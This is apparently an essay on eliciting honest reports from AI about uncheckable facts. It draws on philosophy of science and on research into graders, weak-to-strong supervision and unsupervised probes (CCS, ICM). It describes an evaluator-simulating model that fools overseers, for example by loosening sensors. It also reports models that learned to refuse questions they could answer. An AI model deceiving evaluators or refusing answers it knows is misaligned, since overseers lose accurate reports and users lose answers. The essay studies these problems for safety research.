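A benchmark could test whether a model can tell an unknowable answer from no answer. Suppose it has 50 questions about lost facts, such as Caesar's heartbeat, and 50 about details that novelists never settled. A model that replies "I don't know" to all 100 gets a perfect score for abstention. If the grader instead requires "there is an answer, but nobody can find it" for the lost facts and "there is no answer" for the novels, the same model scores zero, or 50 if the grader accepts "I don't know" for the lost facts. The grader would have to leave out questions like the one about the shade, or accept any reply that explains the dispute, because a single correct label would favour one account of vagueness. But the benchmark could still include many questions on which epistemicists, supervaluationists and Wright would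 agree. Until developers reward the distinction, training gives a model no incentive to make it, and "I don't know" remains a safe reply to both kinds of question.

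## Reporting only what could be observed

A developer who cannot grade a model's answers about hidden things could tell it not to make claims about them. Philosophers of science have debated a similar restriction since 1980, when Bas van Fraassen published *The Scientific Image*. He argued that science can succeed even if its theories are wrong about things too small to see, as long as they are right about everything people could observe.

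### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism as an alternative to scientific realism, the view that science aims at a true account of the whole world, including its unobservable parts, and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. He held that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. In his view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it, for instance by designing experiments and explaining results in its terms. A physicist can therefore accept atomic theory and answer students' questions about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

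The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives a more exact version, with billiard balls as the example. Here a theory is a collection of models, which are structures of objects with properties and relations. One model might contain both billiard balls and molecules. If we remove the molecules, the balls keep their own properties and relations. The theory is empirically adequate if everything observable in the world fits what is left of at least one of its models once the unobservable objects are removed. Two theories can have the same observable parts and still disagree about the molecules. They are then empirically equivalent, although at most one of them is true.

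Roughly, a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller who went close enough could see them. Observability doesn't depend on existence, so flying horses are observable although there aren't any, and electrons are unobservable even if they exist. Van Fraassen counts only unaided observation, so he would say that a biologist looking through a microscope observes an image rather than a cell.

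This position differs from Dummett's. Van Fraassen takes statements about electrons literally, as statements that can be true or false, and denies only that science has to find out which they are. He also allows people to believe in electrons, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he thinks this belief goes beyond what science requires. A developer who turned his view into a rule for AI reports would therefore be stricter than he is.

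### One machine and three rules

Christiano contrasted "Will the machine break tomorrow?", which people can check by waiting, with "Is there hard-to-observe damage in this component?". Developers could give a model any of three rules for answering such questions. Under the truth rule, it reports what is there. Under the observability rule, it reports as fact only what could be observed and treats the rest as a working model for making predictions. Under the evaluator rule, it reports what its evaluators will actually observe.

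Suppose a gear inside a sealed gearbox has a one-centimetre crack. The vibration sensor on the casing has come loose, so its display shows a normal reading. The gear would last another two months, but in three weeks the factory will replace it on schedule and melt it down without looking at it. A model has inferred all of this. Under each rule it answers "no" to the question about tomorrow, and a day later everyone can see that the answer was right.

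The rules lead to different reports about the damage. Under the truth rule, the model reports a crack, and it does the same under the observability rule because anyone who took out the gear and looked would see the crack. Under the evaluator rule, it reports that the inspectors will see no sign of damage. This is true, but an engineer who asked about damage will take it to mean that the gear is sound. The misleading sensor reading is enough to satisfy the rule, and a model that could loosen sensors could also satisfy it by controlling what people see, as with the diamond and the hacked camera.

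If the crack were only a thousandth of a millimetre long, the model would still report it under the truth rule. Under the observability rule, it could not assert that there is a crack, but it could use the crack to calculate that the gear will fail in about four years, and it could assert that prediction. It could also describe the image that an electron microscope would show.

### Observable things that nobody observes

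Under the observability rule, a model can still give answers that nobody can check. Empirical adequacy covers every actual observable event, including past and distant ones. A doctor could have felt Caesar's pulse, so a skipped beat counts as observable, as does a rockfall on a moon that nobody will ever visit. Van Fraassen admitted that empirical adequacy "goes far beyond what we can know at any given time". A model that follows the rule may give its best estimate about Caesar's pulse, and the evaluator still can't check it.

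Several critics have asked why a cautious empiricist should go even this far, and not limit science to what people have actually observed. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen replied in 2003 that if science aimed only at truth about what people had observed, nobody would have a scientific reason to run an experiment that produced something new. The reply also counts against the evaluator rule. A model that only has to say what its evaluators will observe has no reason to suggest taking out the gear. It may even have a reason to discourage them, since each new observation is another chance for its report to be wrong.

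### The success of science

In the 1970s Putnam argued that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. If there are no electrons, it is hard to see why devices designed with electrons in mind work so well. Van Fraassen replied that scientists discard theories whose predictions fail, so the theories that survive are bound to predict well, whether or not they are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his reply with a mouse that runs from a cat. We can explain why the mouse runs without supposing that it recognises its enemy, because mice that failed to run did not live to have offspring.

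Reward training and prediction training select models in much the same way. If training has adjusted a model's weights until it predicts the vibrations of a thousand gearboxes, its success with similar gearboxes is unsurprising and does not show that it represents cracks correctly. But selection explains success less well when the prediction is of a new kind, as scientists' successful predictions often are. If the model had never received an X-ray image and still predicted correctly what X-rays of the gears would show, a realist would say that it must have something roughly right about the metal.

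A constructive empiricist can answer that the model's working picture fits more observations than the ones that shaped it, and that explanation has to stop somewhere. Realists also accept some fundamental laws without explaining them, and physicists no longer insist on explaining why measurements on certain pairs of particles always match. These examples show that we can sometimes do without an explanation, but not that we should do without one for the X-rays, because a crack is an ordinary and testable explanation.

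Realists also argue from the way scientists combine theories. If two theories are true, they are true together, but two empirically adequate theories may not be adequate together. For example, a model might predict a gearbox's noise by supposing that a tiny flaw exists, and predict its temperature by supposing that the same spot is flawless. Each supposition could fit everything observable about its own subject, but they contradict each other, so together they support no prediction. The constructive empiricist can reasonably require that the combined model be adequate too, but then needs a reason to expect that combining successful theories will usually work. Realists expect it to work because they think successful theories are mostly true.

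### Rival theories

Anti-realists about science often argue from empirically equivalent rivals, theories that fit the observations equally well. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré considered a triangle whose corners are three mountain tops. Suppose surveyors measure its angles with light rays and find that they add up to 180 degrees. Space may be flat, as Euclid assumed. Or it may be curved like the surface of a sphere, where a triangle's angles add up to more than 180 degrees, and some force may bend the light just enough to hide the difference. Anti-realists argue that if every theory has such a rival, we never have a reason to believe one and not the other.

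Critics reply that such ties often end, because new instruments and knowledge can let scientists tell the theories apart. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin added that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences, for example by supporting a broader theory that implies it. Critics also doubt that every theory has a serious rival, because many of the known examples are contrived.

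The argument is also a bad one for a constructive empiricist. Gideon Rosen compared the hypothesis that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all observable events, with the hypothesis that it fits only the events observed so far. Present evidence does not favour either, so by the same reasoning we would have no reason to believe that any theory is empirically adequate. A developer who adopts the observability rule because hidden things always allow rival explanations would therefore have to give up predictions about tomorrow as well.

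### The best of a bad lot

Realists often defend belief in unobservable things by inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe the theory that best explains what we observe. Somebody who finds nibbled cheese and hears scratching in the walls concludes that there are mice. Realists say we infer molecules from the behaviour of gases in the same way. This example doesn't settle the dispute, because mice are observable, so a constructive empiricist can believe in them without breaking her own rule.

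Van Fraassen objected that the best explanation people have thought of may be only the best of a bad lot, and false. A model looking for the cause of a gearbox's vibration might compare a crack, a loose bolt and a worn bearing when the real cause is a fan in the next room. Realists can reply that we should believe the best explanation only if it is good enough. The philosopher Stathis Psillos argued that if van Fraassen's case against such inferences succeeded, it would equally undermine constructive empiricism. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, answered Psillos in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997).

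The bad lot problem also affects predictions, since every theory that people have thought of may be wrong about something observable. The model should therefore reserve some credence for explanations it has not considered, whether it follows the truth rule or the observability rule.

Van Fraassen also argued that believers in this kind of inference misuse probability. Suppose 10% of vibrating gearboxes of some type have a cracked gear and the rest have a loose bolt. A crack produces a high whine in 90% of cases and a loose bolt in 10%. Given the whine, the model should assign the two causes equal probability, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. If it then raises the probability of a crack because a crack explains the whine so well, it counts the same evidence twice. A realist can avoid this by using explanatory merit to help decide how plausible a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. She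 would still have to show that simpler or more unified hypotheses are more often true, which van Fraassen denied.

A 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives some support to his suspicion. She asked people to choose between two explanations of a patient's symptoms, a single disease or a combination of two. Most people chose the combination only when she described it as ten times more likely than the single disease. An evaluator with the same preference would often reward a model for giving the simpler explanation even when the model assigned it a lower probability.

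### Where the line falls

The observability rule needs a line between observable and unobservable things. In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), the philosopher Grover Maxwell argued against the idea that the unobservable things in scientific theories are only convenient fictions, and denied that they differ fundamentally from observable things. Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* quotes Maxwell's series of cases, which runs from looking through a window pane to looking through glasses, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power one. No step looks like the point where seeing stops. Van Fraassen accepted that "observable" is vague but replied that a vague distinction is still useful if it has clear cases on both sides.

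Van Fraassen counts distant moons as observable because we could travel to them, but not viruses, because we cannot shrink. Paul Churchland asked why this distinction should matter, since it is only an accident that people can change their position and not their size. Van Fraassen answered that he wasn't claiming any deep difference between moons and viruses. He thought the limits of our experience should affect what we are willing to believe, because experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, a premise he later questioned.

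Churchland also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye, who would say that they see viruses. Van Fraassen replied that "observable" means observable by us, so whether viruses are observable depends on whether we count the humanoids as members of our community. If we do, viruses are observable. Otherwise, we should treat the humanoids like instruments, as reliable indicators of whatever a person with an electron microscope indicates.

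A developer would face the same choice over a model with an ultrasonic probe. If the model counts as a member of our community, it observes the tiny crack and may report it. Otherwise its output is only another instrument reading. The observability rule therefore depends on who belongs to the community, and van Fraassen's definition does not settle whether machines do.

Finnur Dellsén argued in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024) that constructive empiricism gives scientists no reason to extend their powers of observation, since new observations could only turn an adequate theory into an inadequate one. Van Fraassen replied the same year by considering newcomers to a community who report things its original members cannot observe. If instruments can duplicate the reports, any conflict with the accepted theory would have come to light without the newcomers. If instruments cannot duplicate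 them, the original members may reasonably decline to count the reports as observations. Van Fraassen also allowed science to have further aims, such as theories of wider scope. Mohler and Monton (2025), in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that he still excludes truth about unobservable things from those aims.

Van Fraassen's answer would justify caution about an AI's unconfirmed reports. But the reports developers most want from a capable model are the ones they cannot duplicate, and someone who always declines those reports will never learn from them.

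Hacking's argument for believing what microscopes show uses a machine that makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes. We can see the larger grids unaided, and the smallest ones have the same shape when viewed through any of a dozen kinds of microscope that work by unrelated physical processes. Hacking thought it absurd to call this a gigantic coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that saying we made the tiny grids in that shape assumes what is in dispute, and that similarities between images need not have a true explanation. His reply is consistent, but it would apply equally to a crack that a dozen independent instruments had found.

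### The past and the very small

Whether something is observable is a poor guide to how well people can check claims about it. Turner, in *Making Prehistory* (2007), argues that the past is harder to know than the very small. Scientists can manipulate tiny things, for example by crashing particles together, but they cannot change the past. Established theories about tiny things also tend to suggest ways of creating new evidence, as optics helped people build better microscopes. Theories about the past often explain how evidence disappeared. For example, fossilization destroys much of the information about the animal.

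Turner gave the colours of the dinosaurs as an example of something we will never know. Since 2010, however, palaeontologists have inferred the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from the shapes of microscopic pigment structures in their fossils. His example was too pessimistic, but the comparison still holds for facts like Caesar's heartbeat.

A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Turner exaggerates the difference, and discusses the philosopher Carol Cleland's view that the two kinds of science have an equal claim to knowledge. Past events usually leave many traces, so researchers can look for a trace that only one of the competing hypotheses predicts. This works only if such a trace survives, so Cleland's argument is strong for large events, such as an asteroid impact, but not for a single sneeze.

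Turner also claims that constructive empiricism leads to unacceptable scepticism about prehistory, because nobody can see a living dinosaur, just as nobody can see an X-ray photon. The reviewer answers that this depends on whether dinosaurs count as observable. The reviewer considers them closer to observable things than electrons are, because seeing one would not require a significant breach of the fundamental laws of nature. Van Fraassen's definition seems to support the reviewer, since anyone standing near a dinosaur would have seen it.

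But if Turner is wrong about this, the observability rule has strange results. The model may make assertions about Caesar's pulse, which nobody can check, but it may not assert that the tiny crack exists, even though several instruments could confirm it now. It may also assert that a certain dinosaur had a striped tail, but it has to treat the pigment structures, which are its evidence for the stripes, as part of a working model. A developer who adopted the rule to avoid uncheckable claims would exclude some of the best-checked ones.

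### Minds, intentions and hidden faults

People would lose some important answers if an AI made no claims about anything unobservable. Suppose a doctor asks whether an unresponsive patient is in pain. The model might predict the patient's movements, heart rate and recovery equally well whether it assumes she is in pain or not. Under the observability rule it could then offer only those predictions, though the doctor wants to know about the pain itself. Under the truth rule it could also give a credence that she is in pain. The observability rule would need a separate decision about whether experiences count as observable, because the patient feels her pain, but van Fraassen dismissed experiences, considered as entities in their own right, as theoretical entities of "an armchair psychology".

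Intentions raise a similar problem. A court may need to know whether a driver who hit a pedestrian meant to do it. Predicting what the driver will do and say is not enough, because the court has to judge a past act, and an intentional killing and an accident can look the same to a bystander. Someone who asks one AI system whether another is trying to deceive its developers would also want more than a list of the false answers it is likely to give, because an honest mistake and a deliberate deception call for different remedies.

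A model that leaves out hidden faults can still give useful predictions, such as "the gear will fail in four years" or "if you replace it, the machine will last for ten". Van Fraassen held that the truth of statements about what would happen depends on what the speaker holds fixed. If Tom lit a fuse that leads to gunpowder, there would be an explosion, unless we hold fixed that Tom is cautious and would disconnect the fuse first. The model could handle this by stating its assumptions. But an engineer who knows the gear is cracked can work out answers to questions the model never considered, such as whether the gear is safe to sell for use in a smaller machine. With only a list of predictions, she would have to ask the model again.

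A defender of the observability rule could let the model say "there is a crack" the way a physicist says "there are electrons", speaking from within a theory she accepts. The engineer would then hear the same words as under the truth rule, but the developers would grade them differently. Suppose the flaw is really a speck of impurity with the same observable effects as a crack. The report is then false under the truth rule, though no observation will ever reveal the mistake to the developers, while it contains no error under the observability rule because every prediction that follows from it is right.

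## From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A developer who wants a model to report cracks inside sealed gearboxes can reward it only for reports that somebody can check. She may hope that a model trained to be right about opened gearboxes will also be right about sealed ones. To trust a model about Caesar's heartbeat, she would have to hope the same for a question nobody can ever check.

### Stand-in questions

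Experimenters test this hope with stand-in questions, whose answers they know but withhold from training. They train the model on other questions, then compare its answers to the stand-ins with the known ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest two sources of stand-ins. One is problems that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot, where the layperson acts as the evaluator and the expert supplies the correct answers. The other is research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended.

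For gearboxes, this method can give strong evidence. The developer can record the model's reports on a large batch of sealed gearboxes, then open 50 chosen at random. If the model were wrong about 10% of the batch, the chance that all 50 reports were right would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The random choice makes the opened gearboxes representative of the rest. But nobody can draw a random sample of events that left no trace. Every stand-in question differs from the question about Caesar in the way that matters, because somebody could find its answer.

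Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. Running more experiments does not help if they all share the same doubtful assumption. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI system is safe, but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Similarly, suppose a developer is 70% confident that models treat uncheckable questions as they treat checkable stand-ins. If her experiments would succeed whether or not this is true, a hundred successes should leave her confidence at 70%.

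Stand-ins are also limited as a way to tell an honest reporter from an evaluator-simulator. The two earn the same reward wherever the evaluator judges correctly, so a useful stand-in needs an evaluator who gets the answer wrong and an experimenter who knows the right one. Even then, a simulator could pass the test by working out that the experimenter knows the answer and responding truthfully.

### What a grader's knowledge is worth

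In the preprint *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked what a model learns from its grader that carries over to questions the grader never scored. They did 814 runs of reinforcement learning (reward training) on two models that are small by current standards, a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion. In each run, the model learned from 750 trivia questions and could either answer each one or say "I don't know". It earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one the grader rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering earned more on average only when the chance of acceptance was above one half.

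They then tested the model on about 750 new questions. They counted an answer as right if it matched the reference answer or if Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, accepted it after seeing the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on 93% of the items the annotators could settle.

The graders differed in what they knew. In some runs, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights graded with the answer key. Sonnet and five judges of about the students' size, including the same Qwen model, graded from their own knowledge. Each of these five judges gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for accepting it. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore also tried higher thresholds, at which each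 judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers.

The students memorised wrong answers that a lenient judge had rewarded. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

Training with correct verdicts carried over to new questions just as poorly. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version, which answered every new question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, as often as the trained model did. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below their untrained versions. Models trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above theirs, and models trained by the judge that saw the answers scored 1.0 above, differences small enough to be chance.

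Tracking individual questions gives a similar result. Per 100 new questions, training with these three knowledgeable graders turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. Some of these changes come from training itself, since models that learned only from their own majority answers, with no outside knowledge, corrected 0.8 answers and spoiled 1.1. After allowing for this, the three graders' knowledge added between 0.4 and 1.2 right answers per 100 questions.

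Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that no grader is available when the model gets a new question. Rewarding the model for naming Canberra as the capital of Australia doesn't teach it the capital of Burkina Faso. Training can teach the model to rely on its own confidence, but the untrained model could already do that by answering 32 times. Training on the form of an answer does carry over to new questions, because form doesn't depend on the question. Training with one judge taught Llama to answer in full sentences, and on one dataset it then got right about a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

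### Twelve verdicts about former states

A grader's doubts about a kind of question also carried over to other questions of that kind. In one dataset, 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the Qwen judge, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of the 12 answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right, but at that setting it accepted only probabilities above 0.98. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered 99% of the questions about present-day states.

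To find out whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied another judge's rejections, with no judge taking part in training. They then changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
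| 12 | 97% | 76% |

This grader was so strict that Llama refused nearly a third of the capitals even when it rejected none of the twelve. A more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, gave a cleaner result. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when this grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them all. Both figures average three runs, and the results of the two sets of runs did not overlap.

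Llama still knew most of the capitals it had refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them. Overall accuracy and the rate of abstention would not have revealed the problem, because the judges' students refused to give about as many answers they knew as students of equally strict graders that rejected answers at random. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges doubted the same answers.

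Neither an honest reporter nor an accurate evaluator-simulator would behave this way. An honest reporter would have answered Rome for the Roman Empire, because that was still Llama's best estimate. An accurate simulator would have given the answers that the judge would accept. The Qwen judge would have accepted 25 of the 187 capitals, but its students refused to give 95% of those. They had learned the cruder rule of refusing questions about former states. If graders often rejected well-founded estimates about lost facts, a model might similarly stop giving estimates about any lost fact, though nobody has tested this.

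These experiments give little reassurance about more capable models. The students did not learn to predict their judge's verdicts answer by answer, but they had only 120 training steps and a penalty that kept them close to their original behaviour. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions changed, and Llama's accuracy fell by half in two runs. The experiments also covered only short factual answers. Yue and Vance tried to extend the test to open-ended requests but trained no models, because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

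### A model graded by its own majority

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, the model might do as well without it. Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, training rewarded that answer, whether or not it was true. Otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, the resulting models scored on average 0.2 points lower than those trained with the answer key. They also still answered most of the questions about former-state capitals. Llama refused 11% of them and Qwen refused 9%.

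The method works only if the model's agreement with itself is a good guide to its accuracy. On one dataset, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of the 32 agreed, so the threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, and the model scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. A threshold of 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers. Models graded by Sonnet also scored 2.0 points higher on average than the self-graded models, so a knowledgeable grader still helps somewhat.

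No such sample exists for uncheckable questions. Suppose a model answers 25 times out of 32 that the number of dinosaurs was odd. The vote would reward "odd", although no evidence favours it over "even", and the model would learn to state its own habit as fact. But when a model has relevant evidence, as in the gearbox case, its answers would at least come from that evidence and not from the preferences of a grader who lacks it.

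### Weak supervisors and strong students

Earlier research tested whether a model can learn from an evaluator who makes mistakes and still outperform them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of human evaluators and large ones in place of future systems that know more than people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on these partly wrong labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to show the best it could do.

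Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

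A GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language questions. The weakest supervisors produced almost no gain on chess puzzles, and the PGR was only about 0.1 for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers also rewarded the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels. This raised the PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

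Unlike most tests with stand-ins, this one can catch an evaluator-simulator, because the experimenters know where the supervisor is wrong. In the most informative variation, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, so copying it took no effort. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the bonus for confidence. Much of the success in the main experiments therefore seems to have depended on the students being bad at predicting the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students even copied those mistakes less often than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warned that future models, trained on human writing, may predict human mistakes very well.

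The pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on a random 30% of yes-or-no questions. A student that learns the truth matches 70% of the labels, and no other rule would match more on new questions. If the supervisor is instead wrong on the longest 30% of the questions, a student can match every label by learning to give the wrong answer to long questions. When Burns and colleagues created errors like these, the students picked them up much faster than errors from a weak model. An evaluator's mistakes about hidden things are unlikely to be random, because she may consistently prefer a simple explanation or an answer that agrees with the camera.

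A high PGR would not prove that a student is reporting honestly, either. The student's training text includes people's answers to many similar questions, so it could also score well by simulating a well-informed person instead of its supervisor. The vision experiment reduces this worry, because the stronger model had learned from images without labels. But people can check what is in a picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student would report honestly on something nobody recorded, such as Caesar's heartbeat.

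### Later limits on weak supervision

Researchers have since tried to explain the gains. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. They investigated whether the student improves because the two models know different things. If so, the gains should shrink as models become more alike, and they found that the mistakes of different developers' models are becoming more similar.

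*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives another, theoretical reason for caution. In its framework, training a model briefly on a weak supervisor's labels doesn't lead to the correct function, even with unlimited data, because both the model's starting point and the labels are biased. Mixing the two generally leaves a bias, just as averaging a clock that is five minutes fast with one that is two minutes fast doesn't give the right time. The result depends on the framework's assumptions, but it is consistent with the gap that kept appearing in the experiments.

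By 2026 researchers still reported a gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can severely harm a student's learning when new questions differ from its training questions. Its method uses a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are correct, and trains the student on those. The subtitle describes the result as "near-lossless". Better filtering removes errors that a simulator could copy, but even perfect filtering would only restore the tie between the honest reporter and the simulator.

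### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train a model only on questions whose answers people can label correctly, then test it on harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the gain from training on hard questions a model also gets from training on easy ones. They called this the supervision gap recovered, which is (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained), where each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions. For example, if an untrained model gets 40% of the hard questions right, and training on hard questions raises this to 60% and training on easy ones to 56%, the supervision gap recovered is 16/20, or 80%. On four sets of questions in science, mathematics and general reasoning, they usually found that it was between 70% and 100%. They also noted that performance may start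 to decline when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

An earlier result in chess was less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained evaluators instead. A model learned to score solutions to easier problems, then scored solutions to harder ones, and those scores served as the reward for another model. This relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes. That paper's own method handles questions that span several fields, where no single expert knows the answer but each can rule out some options. Neither approach works for Caesar's heartbeat,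 because no expert can rule out "yes" or "no", and judging either answer is no easier than finding it.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested the idea more finely. Instead of asking people how hard each question was, they used the results of thousands of language models and a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

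P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher is right about 73% of the time. The difficulties came from fitting this formula to the models' recorded answers and had little to do with human measures such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each of six sets of questions into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

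These results limit what Hase and colleagues' figures can support, because a good result between two broad levels of difficulty may not hold across a wide gap. The figures also don't distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator of a well-informed marker, because the training labels were correct and somebody knew the answers to the hard questions too.

A question that nobody can check can't be placed on Kordi and colleagues' scale, because estimating its difficulty would require marking models' answers to it. A question about Caesar's heartbeat is also not just a harder version of one about a living patient, since a more able model would not know the answer either. With Alice's thoughts or a sealed gearbox, the model may have evidence that its evaluators lack, and then it matters a great deal whether honesty on checked questions carries over. The experiments show that some habits do carry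 over, including bad ones, and that how far they carry depends on how similar the new questions are to the ones in training. Nobody can know how similar an unchecked question is, in this sense, without checking it.

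## Rewarding consistency and agreement

A developer doesn't have to depend on that similarity if she can compute a reward for the unchecked questions themselves. If a model says in one answer that a sealed gear is cracked and in another that it is sound, she knows without opening the gearbox that one answer is wrong. She can also ask two models the same question and compare their answers. Neither method needs an answer key, so she could use both for questions about Alice's thoughts or Caesar's heartbeat. But false answers can be consistent, and models can agree on a mistake.

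### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small formula applied to the activations, gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The researchers fitted the probe without telling it any correct answers, by minimising the average of this loss:

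loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the other part, the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, while probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored better. They described a way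 to choose between the readings without labels, but did not use it for these figures.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth also minimize the loss. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so its loss is zero. The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that fitting will find them.

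In experiments, CCS probes often learned features other than the one they were meant to find. When researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, many probes learned to tell which word was there, and their accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompts included the opinion of Alice, a character whom everyone copies, the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could learn an evaluator's opinion in the same way, so a low loss does not show whether it has found the truth or what an evaluator would say.

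The confidence term also penalizes justified uncertainty about lost facts. Someone with no evidence about whether Caesar's heart skipped a beat should give "yes" and "no" about equal probability, for a loss of 0.25, but a probe that is certain of either answer has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues compared this term to the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. But someone can be sure that Caesar's heart either skipped a beat or did not without having any reason to be sure which.

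### Internal coherence maximisation

A later method searches for a whole set of consistent labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It starts with a model that has learned to predict text but has had no reward training, and a collection of unlabelled claims. It looks for the set of "true" and "false" labels, D, with the highest score

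U(D) = α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair should be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The model predicts the labels from each other best when they favour honesty and correct code, so that set scores highest.

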